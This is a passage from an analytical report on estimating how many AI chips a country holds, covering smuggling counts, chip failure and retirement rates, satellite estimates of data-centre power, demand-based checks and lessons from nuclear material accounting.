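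Chips from seizures and dealers are a poor sample. Suppose a company has numbered a million chips in order, and customs officers seize a rack of 72 made in the same week, with a highest number of 400,500. The formula gives about 406,000 chips, with a 95% upper limit of 418,000, and both are less than half the true total. The margin is too narrow because 72 chips from one rack amount to one observation. Dealers' stock is also biased towards models that are easy to resell, and a secret government data centre would sell none of its chips.

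Ecologists have a method that doesn't need consecutive numbers. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. An estimator could compare two separate lists of serial numbers from smuggled chips, one from dealers and one from seizures:

*total = chips on list A × chips on list B ÷ chips on both lists*

If two lists of serial numbers cover 400 and 500 chips and have two chips in common, the estimated total is 100,000. With one match the estimate would double, and with three it would fall to about 67,000. The method assumes that every chip has the same chance of appearing on each list. Chips that are resold often are more likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low, and chips that are never resold or seized are left out.

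The lists of serial numbers would have to be long, because Epoch AI's median estimates imply about 449,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Two random lists of 500 of these chips would have, on average, less than one chip in common. For an average of ten matches, each list would need about 2,100 serial numbers.

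## How many chips have failed or been retired?

Serial numbers, revenue, wafer counts and customs records track chips only as they enter the stock, so they don't show whether a chip has since burned out or been scrapped. Epoch AI's totals still include failed and retired chips. It says chips typically last three to six years and acknowledges that owners may already have retired some chips from 2022.

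Many breakdowns don't reduce a country's stock of chips. A temporary fault stops a chip only until someone restarts the program or resets the hardware. A permanent failure removes the chip from the stock unless the maker can repair it. Fire, war or deliberate scrapping can destroy chips. Owners also retire working chips, usually because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. A retired chip stays in the national stock unless its owner scraps it or sells it abroad, so chips put in storage or sold to another company in the same country still count.

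### From faults to losses

Companies that train large models publish a lot about faults, because one bad chip can halt a job running on thousands of others. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, according to 3DTested. Faults in the GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in their HBM another 72. To get an annual rate, divide the faults by the chips' combined running time:

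*16,384 chips × 54 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,424 chip-years*

*220 faults ÷ 2,424 chip-years ≈ 9% a year*

Compute Law Blog gives this 9% as the annual failure rate of heavily used training clusters. If all these failures were permanent, Meta would have scrapped about 1,500 of these chips a year. But only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work, and automated systems handled the rest. Technicians may have replaced some faulty GPUs later, after the software had moved the job to other machines, but probably far fewer than 220.

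*Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training jobs, separates faults after which the same hardware can carry on from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a ByteDance measurement in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarts resolved 73%. Excluding these shares of failures would cut Llama 3's 9% to 7% or 2.5%. Even the lower figure would include chips that needed only a reset.

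Other published rates would give even less plausible losses. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 30 minutes.

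| Cluster | Published rate | Failures per 100 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| BlueLM, at first | 2% a day | 730 |
| BlueLM, after fixes | 0.1% a day | 37 |
| IBM | 2–5% a month | 24–60 |
| 100,000 GPUs (estimate) | one every 30 minutes | 18 |
| Llama 3 | 220 in 54 days | 9 |

If every failure in the BlueLM cluster had destroyed a chip, fewer than one chip in a thousand would have lasted a year at the original failure rate. The operators cut that rate twentyfold by addressing recurring problems such as memory errors and keeping faulty machines out of large jobs, so the failure rate depended heavily on maintenance.

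IBM's and BlueLM's rates may count servers rather than individual GPUs. A server with eight GPUs can stop because of one bad GPU, power supply or cable, so counting all eight GPUs as lost each time would overstate the loss at least eightfold.

### Replacements at Delta and Titan

A better measure is the number of chips that operators actually replaced. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, report it for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They searched its system logs for critical errors and merged repeated messages about the same problem:

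| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Errors per chip per year | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacement rate per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95% range for that rate | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–3% |

The A100s had about 3,700 critical errors for every chip that operators replaced. About 60% of those errors came from the unit that manages memory addresses, and a user's faulty program can trigger errors of that kind. Most of the others cleared after a reset. Temporary faults put the average server out of service about 0.7% of the time.

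The last row of the table accounts only for the chance variation in a count as small as six replacements. Commercial clusters may also lose chips faster than Delta, because Delta's GPUs were busy only 41–51% of the time on average. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous set of research notes, reports that Meta ran 24,000 A100s at over 80% utilization in another study.

When a row of memory cells fails, the H100 can switch to a spare row, but it has the same 512 spares as the A100 for 2.4 times as much memory. The switch failed eight times on Delta's H100s in five months, but never on its A100s in two and a half years. Operators replaced two H100s, both because of memory problems. If spare rows run out as the chips age, the H100's loss rate could rise well above 0.82%.

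New models can also fail early. *GPU Useful Life* reports a claim by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that 15% of deployed Blackwell chips have to go back to the maker. The maker repairs or replaces them, so the stock doesn't shrink by 15%. A count based on sales revenue leaves out free replacements, so subtracting the chips they replaced would make the total too low.

Owners of smuggled chips, by contrast, can hardly return them under warranty. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 130,000 Blackwell chips were smuggled into China in 2025. If 15% of these failed early and were not repaired, China would have lost about 20,000.

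Delta's records are too short to show what happens to chips after five or six years. The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two kinds of error that could lead Titan's operators to replace a GPU. One was a memory error in two bits at once, which the chip could detect but not correct. The other was the loss of the GPU's connection to its host processor.

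*SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned dataset of 19,319 Titan GPUs, of which 3,093 had the memory error first and 1,127 the connection error. Together that is 22% of the GPUs in nearly seven years:

*annual rate = 1 − (1 − 0.218)^(1/7) ≈ 3.5%*

This is only a rough figure. Titan had room for about 19,200 GPUs, so some of the 19,319 must have been replacements that arrived later and had less time to fail, which makes the true failure rate higher. But not every error necessarily led to a replacement. GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, and earlier research linked failures to heat, so a rate from one building may not apply to another. Cui and colleagues decline to compare Delta with Titan because the hardware has changed so much.

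About 15,000 of Titan's GPUs had no recorded failure of either kind. Most of them probably left service when the operators shut the machine down, so retirement probably removed several times as many GPUs as failure did.

### How long owners keep working chips

Company accounts may indicate when chips will be retired, because firms spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years and $10,000 a year over three. Amazon lengthened its depreciation schedule for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). SpaceDaily reports that cloud companies typically assumed about six years before the AI boom.

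Critics think six years is too long a depreciation period for AI chips. The investor Michael Burry estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University said that wear and obsolescence together make six years "hard to sustain". The research firm Alpine Macro thinks such fears are overstated, and SiliconANGLE argues that GPUs stay useful much longer than many critics claim.

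This dispute is mainly about how much money old chips will earn. A chip that has lost its value in the accounts can still run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains when an owner would switch one off. If a data centre can't get more electricity, its owner has a good reason to replace old chips with newer ones that do more computing with the same power. Suppose an H100 needs 1,250 watts, including cooling and its share of the server, and a Blackwell chip needs 2,000. Ten megawatts would then run 8,000 H100s, or 5,000 Blackwells, which have the computing capacity of 12,500 H100s.

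A Chinese company that has electricity but can't legally buy Blackwells has less reason than an American cloud company to retire its older chips. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour, so it is worth running as long as its output is worth more than that. Lifespans observed at American cloud companies may therefore underestimate how long chips stay in use in a country that is under export controls or has agreed to limit new chips.

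There is little direct evidence of chips being retired. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired an A100 server, according to the blogger Sean Goedecke. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so on the four-year depreciation schedule that Amazon adopted that year, the oldest of these servers would have had no book value by 2024. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Both companies benefit if people believe that chips last, but inventing such specific claims would be risky.

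Goedecke also doubts the widely repeated figure of three years for chip lifespan, because the engineer behind it seems to have offered a casual estimate rather than a failure rate. ChinaTalk uses three years in its cost comparisons too. *GPU Useful Life* reports that ChinaTalk acknowledges that chips can last much longer and that three years may simply be when an upgrade pays off.

Epoch AI measured how long chips are used to train frontier AI models, counting from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked in the top ten by training compute. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that had left frontier training, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. These chips can still run finished models or train smaller ones for years, so this measure is a poor guide to when they leave the stock.

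Resale prices could show how much demand remains for old chips, but the published ones are weak evidence. IntuitionLabs notes that the H100 figures it found are indicative quotes, not completed sales. Princeton CITP expects demand to be limited because Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, and each one lowers what buyers will pay for older chips. Resale matters to a national count even at low prices. If an American cloud company sold 10,000 A100s to a broker in Dubai, the chips would move from one country's stock to another's without adding to Nvidia's revenue.

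### Growth hides losses until production stops

Like errors about old chips, disagreement about lifespans matters little while the stock is growing fast. If output doubles every *T* years, going back one doubling time halves the total ever made, so the share older than *a* years is:

*share older than a years = 2^(−a/T)*

| Age | Output doubles every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
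| Over 3 years | 3% | 6% | 35% |
| Over 4 years | 0.9% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Over 6 years | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13% |

Epoch AI found that the world's total computing capacity has recently doubled every nine months. At that pace, 6% of the total would have been lost if every chip failed after three years, and 0.4% if every chip lasted six years. The true shares are probably smaller, because Epoch AI also found that new capacity grew about sixfold a year in 2023, so less of the total dates from before then.

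China's legally imported chips are older than average. The A100s, A800s and H800s in ChinaTalk's table of purchases all date from before the export rules of October 2023. They make up 216,000 of the 463,000 H100e, so a strict three-year lifespan would remove 47% of China's legal purchases from the count. Those chips are still less than 5% of the roughly 4.8 million H100e in China under ChinaTalk's November model.

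Chips don't all die on the same birthday, so it is more realistic to assume that a fixed share *r* fails or goes for scrap each year:

*working chips = sum over all years of (chips added that year) × (1 − r)^(age in years)*

When output doubles every nine months, the average chip is only about 1.1 years old, so the share lost so far is roughly 1.1 times the annual rate. The table applies this to a state that has received 5 million H100e in total and then stops making and importing chips:

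| Annual loss | Working when supply stops | Five years later | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.89 million | 4.42 million | 4.00 million |
| 5% | 4.74 million | 3.67 million | 2.84 million |
| 10% | 4.49 million | 2.65 million | 1.56 million |

On the day supply stops, the lowest and highest estimates differ by 0.4 million, much less than the uncertainty about smuggling or Huawei's output. Ten years later they differ by 2.4 million, and the loss rate has become one of the largest unknowns in the count.

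The constant rate is itself an assumption. Parts that wear out fail faster with age, and no public study has followed A100s or H100s for ten years. A formula that allows for wear is:

*share surviving after t years = 0.95^((t/3)^k)*

Whatever the value of *k*, 5% of the chips are lost within three years. With *k* = 1, the loss rate is constant and 84% survive for ten years. With *k* = 3, the loss rate rises with age and only 15% survive that long. Two and a half years of data from Delta can't show which value of *k* is closer to the truth.

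### Proving that a chip is gone

Once an agreement stopped or limited new supply, a state could hide chips by exaggerating its losses. If the state in the table reported losses of 10% a year when the real rate was 2%, it could hide about 1.8 million H100e within five years. It could cite the published 9% fault rate from Llama 3, which appears to support the claim.

Inspectors would therefore need evidence that particular chips had failed or been destroyed. This is fairly easy for a retired chip that still works. The inspector switches it on, has it sign a message with its cryptographic key, and watches it being shredded. A failed chip can't sign a message, so the state would have to hand it over, and the inspector would match it to a serial number recorded while the chip still worked.

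Without that earlier record, a returned die is weak evidence that a working chip failed, because chip factories routinely produce defective dies. At the 35% yield estimated for Huawei's newer dies, a factory makes nearly two bad dies for every good one. A state could package these rejects and hand them over as failed chips. Inspectors could also send a random sample to a laboratory to check the dies' design. If 60 chips from a large batch all passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the batch had the wrong dies. But a factory reject of the right design would pass too, so inspectors would still need the serial record.

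Some losses, such as those from a fire or an air strike, leave little to inspect. Inspectors could keep counting these chips until the state found the remains. Chips sent abroad for repair are easier to check, because the maker and another country's customs service would both have records of them.

An agreement could also accept a small rate of loss without proof, so that inspectors don't have to collect every failed chip. An allowance of 1% a year would cover the replacement rates that Cui and colleagues found at Delta. With a stock of 5 million chips, a state could then report 50,000 as lost in the first year and about 245,000 over five years, without proof. If the state's real losses were 0.4% a year, it could secretly keep nearly 150,000 of those chips.

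## Can data centres and electricity use confirm the count?

Production, sales and loss records track the chips themselves, but an estimator can also check the count by looking at data centres. Working AI chips use electricity and give off heat, and tens of thousands of them in one place need cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite photographs. An estimator can measure that equipment and estimate how many chips it could support.

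Epoch AI finds large AI data centres for a public database through news reports, company announcements and building permits, then buys satellite images of the sites. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In China a building often hides the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

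### From fans to chips

The conversion takes two steps:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × overhead for other equipment)*

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates from the fans' size that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out to about 212 megawatts of heat. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the building has about 191 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI assumes a large cloud company's data centre needs up to 1.2 times its IT power in total, so the building could draw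 about 230 megawatts.

The chips use only part of the IT power, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Epoch AI's combined factor for this, based on Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, is 1.74. A B200 rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs about 1,740 watts of IT power. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, but the same 191 megawatts could run any of these:

| Chips in the building | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
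|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 1,740 W | 110,000 | 274,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,220 W | 157,000 | 157,000 |
| Huawei Ascends, mostly 910Cs | 1,500 W | 127,000 | 91,000 |

The computing capacity varies threefold with the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. If the company hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the building's owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

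The power figures are fairly accurate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the first Colossus data centre at 200,000 H100s and H200s and 300 megawatts. That is 1,500 watts per chip including cooling, within the 1,460 to 1,710 watts that the method above gives. Epoch AI's cooling model predicted 77% to 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but the model was tuned on some of the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

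Cooling estimates can also expose an exaggerated claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Its reported 550,000 Blackwell chips would need about 960 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI found cooling for only about 350 megawatts. This did not show whether the other chips were already on site, either switched off or still in crates. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the site at 946 megawatts.

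### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres by computing capacity. They estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate has four steps:

1. The cooling towers on four buildings could support up to 286 megawatts of IT power.
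2. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in satellite images, and an earlier image showed water vapour above some of the towers.
3. About 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI reduces its estimates by the same proportion. That leaves 170 megawatts for the three running buildings.
4. Huawei's estimated sales, with an allowance for the time between sale and installation, suggest about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

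Together these chips come to about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). As checks on the power estimate of 286 megawatts, Xataka reports that the substation has a capacity of 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230 megawatts. Both are reasonably close to the estimate, although operators sometimes install fewer generators than they would need at peak load.

Applying the factor of 1.4 to the computing capacity gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. The occupancy rate adds about as much uncertainty, because it describes the whole zone, not just Huawei's buildings. Those buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 if half full. Even 113,000 would be only a tenth of Colossus 2, so the gap between the two sites is much more certain than the number of chips at Horinger. Much of the gap comes from the lower efficiency of Horinger's chips, since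 the site has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing capacity.

Horinger can't confirm the estimates of Huawei's output, because Epoch AI used those estimates to decide which chips were inside. A national count would also require finding many other sites. China would need about 30 sites of Horinger's size to hold the 2.4 million H100e implied by Epoch AI's 10% share, and about 60 to hold the 4.8 million in ChinaTalk's November model.

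Plans for new sites are a poor guide to the number of chips. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another site in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on Huawei's production. Those 160,000 chips would be half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre for Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 476,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's expected output for the year. An estimator who assumed that Z.ai's data centre was already full could overcount by hundreds of thousands of H100e.

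### Amazon's Trainium2 chips

Amazon is a rare case where outsiders can compare a site-based estimate with a company's own total. In its separate *Methodology* for chip sales, Epoch AI describes a model that starts from two large data centres Amazon built for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, it puts about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 at Madison, Mississippi. To get from these two sites to all of Amazon's chips, it divides by two shares:

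*total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)*

Epoch AI assumes that the sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. It estimates a total of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's disclosed figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval.

This is weaker support for the method than it seems, because Epoch AI published this version of the model after Amazon's disclosure. Its original estimate, which also relied on these two sites, was 2.5 million. Under the assumed shares, Amazon's total is 1.3 to 2.4 times the number of chips at the two sites, so even a perfect count there would have left the total uncertain by almost a factor of two. If the two sites held 1.03 million chips, they had 74% of Amazon's total, close to the highest share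 the assumptions allow. Epoch AI may also have overestimated the chips at the sites, since Amazon had confirmed only that New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 by October.

### How much of the world's capacity is on the map?

For a whole country, the share of chips at unlisted sites is even harder to guess. Public lists have improved but still miss a lot:

| List | Date | Estimated share of world AI computing capacity |
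|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 10–20% |
| Epoch AI's data centres | November 2025 | about 15% |
| Epoch AI's data centres | December 2026 | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

The November 2025 figure comes from PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* and covers 13 sites. Most of the sites that Epoch AI has added since are also in the United States. Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the capacity it has found by its estimate of all the chips ever sold. If the sales estimate is too high, coverage will look too low, so the 46% can't test the sales figures.

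Large sites are the easiest to find. Pilz and colleagues' list included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, a much higher share than its overall coverage. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and says that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant capacity. Some large buildings are still hard to measure. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, but one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, a new campus in Inner Mongolia has no central chiller plant, so a model based on chillers would not work there.

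China also has many more buildings to check. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the country had 633 large and hyperscale data centres in 2023. Most of them were probably for ordinary computing. Dozens more are under construction in Inner Mongolia alone, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*.

China publishes a national total, but it is hard to use as a check. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that the total was 788 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. The research firm IDC expected about 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year, or 1.05 million H100e, while ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate for chips inside China was about 1.9 million H100e. The official total may leave out some private clusters, or ChinaTalk's estimate may be too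 high, but outsiders can't tell which without a list of the sites the official total covers.

A state that wanted to hide chips would avoid large sites. It takes 40,000 B200 chips to provide 100,000 H100e, and they need about 70 megawatts of IT power. They would require a substation and rows of cooling units at a single site, but could sit among other servers in ordinary commercial data centres if spread over 14 sites of five megawatts each. Even the 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips claimed by SemiAnalysis would fit in 300 such sites.

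National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal AI chips. If all 4.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's November model used as much power per H100e as Horinger's chips, they would draw about 14 gigawatts including cooling, only a little over 1% of China's average electricity demand.

Meter readings from a single site are more useful. If a state declared 20,000 B200s in a building, those chips would draw at most about 49 megawatts, including cooling. If the utility's records showed a steady 80 megawatts, inspectors could ask what else was inside. A reading of 20 megawatts would be much less informative, because the chips might be idle.

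### Estimating chips from the work they do

ChinaTalk has tried a whole-country check that doesn't require finding any buildings. It estimated how much computing China's AI services and model training need, then worked out how many chips that would take. The ChinaTalk calculation has three parts:

- **Running models:** chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100e working without a break. ChinaTalk assumes that installed chips are busy 55% of the time, which gives 431,000.
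- **Training models:** Chinese developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. This figure builds on DeepSeek's published 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, which ChinaTalk raises by half because it suspects underreporting. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.
- **Idle and undelivered chips:** the first two parts come to about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all China's chips are operating at any moment, and divides by 20% to get 2.8 million.

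The result is almost identical to ChinaTalk's supply-side total. The two authors worked separately and compared results only at the end, so neither adjusted an estimate to fit the other. But the last step divides the demand figure by 20%, a share based on conversations and commonly suggested ranges. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The supply-side interval, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is almost as wide. The two ranges would overlap even if one method were off by a factor of two, so the close match between the central figures is mostly luck.

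The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or for the next training run, and dividing by 20% allows for them again. Dividing only the chips in use, about 237,000 H100e for running models and an average of 34,000 for training, by the same 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published total.

The spring agreement doesn't seem to have lasted in ChinaTalk's own projections. ChinaTalk saw no reason why Chinese demand wouldn't grow about fivefold a year, as global use has, which would imply about 11 million H100e by the end of 2026. Its November supply figures imply about 6 million. More efficient models could explain some of the difference, since they need fewer chips for the same work.

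A demand-based estimate also covers only the uses the estimator can think of. ChinaTalk allows 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems, and calls this its least reliable number because military use leaves almost no public trace. Chips in storage do no work and draw no power, so neither demand-based nor electricity-based estimates would count them.

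## How accurate has nuclear material accounting been?

Governments have kept accounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), the main ingredients of nuclear weapons, since the 1940s. The United States has published the gap between its accounts and the stock it can find, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has checked the accounts of states that gave up weapons programmes. Chip counts have no such history, so the nuclear record is the best guide to how accurate a national count can become after decades of practice.

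### Comparing the books with the stock

A plant's accounts imply how much material it should hold. The operator then measures what is there, and the gap is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

*MUF = opening stock + receipts + production − removals − measured closing stock*

A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one is an apparent gain. The U.S. Department of Energy has used the term "inventory difference" since 1978, but the IAEA still uses MUF.

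The result is almost never zero, because repeated measurements of the same material differ slightly. Inspectors therefore estimate the standard deviation, σ, that measurement error alone would produce. Suppose a plant receives and ships 1,000 kg of plutonium a year. It measures each flow to within 5 kg, and its opening and closing stocks to within 1 kg each. If the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

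*σ = √(5² + 5² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 7.2 kg*

If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will investigate any MUF above 1.64σ, or about 12 kg. A thief who took 12 kg would have an even chance of staying below that limit. The loss has to reach about 3.3σ, or 24 kg, before inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing it. The IAEA estimates that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for one weapon, so this plant could lose nearly three weapons' worth and inspectors would still have less than a 95% chance of noticing.

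Monthly balances would lower the smallest detectable loss to about 5 kg, because less material flows through the plant in a month, but a thief could still take 4 kg every month. A scale that always reads slightly high is a separate problem, because its errors don't average out over time.

Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of one weapon's worth of the most sensitive material. Some critics think a weapon needs only an eighth to a half of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA assumes. If they are right, the loss of enough material for a weapon would be harder to detect than this target implies.

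### America's missing plutonium

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) updates a history that the department first published in 1996. The two versions give this balance, in tonnes:

| | 1944–1994 | 1944–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced and received | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Discarded as waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Other removals, such as weapons tests and decay | 5.8 | 6.2 |
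| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stock implied by the books | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Stock on hand | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| **Inventory difference** | **2.8** | **2.4** |

The remaining difference is about 2% of all the plutonium the government ever acquired. At 8 kg per weapon, it would be enough for 300 weapons.

Theft is an unlikely explanation for most of the difference. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 history, 68% of the difference arose before the late 1960s, while operators were still measuring plutonium and calculating reactor output less accurately than they later could. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences. This suggests measurement error, but only weakly, because theft would also be easiest to hide at those sites.

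Dismantling the plants gave better evidence about the missing plutonium. Plutonium sticks to ducts, pipes and glove boxes, and crews who cleaned out Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, and Hanford, a production site in Washington state, recovered 0.4 tonnes that the records had listed as missing. The US Department of Energy attributes another 0.8 tonnes to waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s, which contained more plutonium than the records showed.

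Between the two reports, the department's estimate of plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. New discards account for 4.4 tonnes of the increase, and most of the rest comes from corrected estimates for old waste. The 9.7 tonnes is 1.9 tonnes more than the books record as discarded, which would explain about four-fifths of the inventory difference. This is only a rough check, since the estimate and the books don't cover exactly the same waste.

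The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimated in 2010 that the United States had discarded 12.7 tonnes of plutonium. If so, the unrecorded waste would be about 4.9 tonnes, twice the inventory difference, and the government would probably have produced more plutonium than it recorded. Even with full access to its own sites, the government still can't say to within a few tonnes how much plutonium it discarded.

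### Enriched uranium, Britain, Russia and North Korea

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* reports that the country had acquired 864.4 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU by 1996 and couldn't account for 3.2 tonnes, or 0.4%. That is a much smaller share than for plutonium, but it leaves out discrepancies inside the large enrichment plants, where operators can't separate HEU from other uranium.

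The national figure understates the combined error across sites because apparent gains at some sites cancel apparent losses at others. Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, had an apparent loss of 1,017 kg, while the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had an apparent gain of 422 kg. Across the government's sites, apparent losses total 2,048 kg and apparent gains total 437 kg, for a net loss of 1,611 kg. Epoch AI's errors on Hopper and Blackwell chips partly canceled in the same way.

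Britain, by contrast, found a surplus. In 2000, its Ministry of Defence reviewed the history of its military plutonium and concluded that the weapons programme held about 0.3 tonnes more than the surviving records implied, in a stock of about 3.5 tonnes. A surplus means that the records omitted some production or overstated some removals, and similar errors in a country under inspection could hide a reserve.

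Outsiders' estimates of another state's stock are much less accurate. Russia has published no history like the American one, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, puts its HEU at about 680 tonnes, plus or minus 120. That 120 tonnes would be enough for thousands of weapons. For North Korea, the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker estimated 25 to 48 kg of plutonium and 600 to 950 kg of HEU at the end of 2020. His uranium range depends on assumptions about the size of enrichment plants that inspectors can't enter, much as estimates of Huawei's output depend on wafer numbers that SMIC doesn't publish.

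### South Africa's declaration

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The agency then had to judge whether a state that had made highly enriched uranium in secret for years had declared all of it. The agency's 1992 report, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*, describes how a team audited the records and measured samples of the uranium.

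The team found an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance of the pilot plant that had made the HEU, and another at a larger plant that made reactor fuel. The cause may have been the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Managers thought the tails were worth little and had never set up a formal programme to check how they were measured. They had also been unwilling to stop production to measure material inside the equipment.

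Small errors in measuring the tails matter because enrichment produces so much of them. Making 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 5.1 kg of uranium-235, leaves about 1,000 kg of tails. If the operator recorded the tails as 0.20% uranium-235 when the true figure was 0.22%, then 0.2 kg of uranium-235 would seem to be missing, equal to 4% of the amount in the product.

Since the balance couldn't settle the question, the team compared it with other evidence, including electricity use, shutdowns and registers of material fed into the plant. Inspection agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The records were consistent with one another, and in September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete.

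Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built seven nuclear devices and then destroyed them. The inspectors had already visited Building 5000, where the early weapons work probably took place, but their hosts had told them it was an abandoned research facility.

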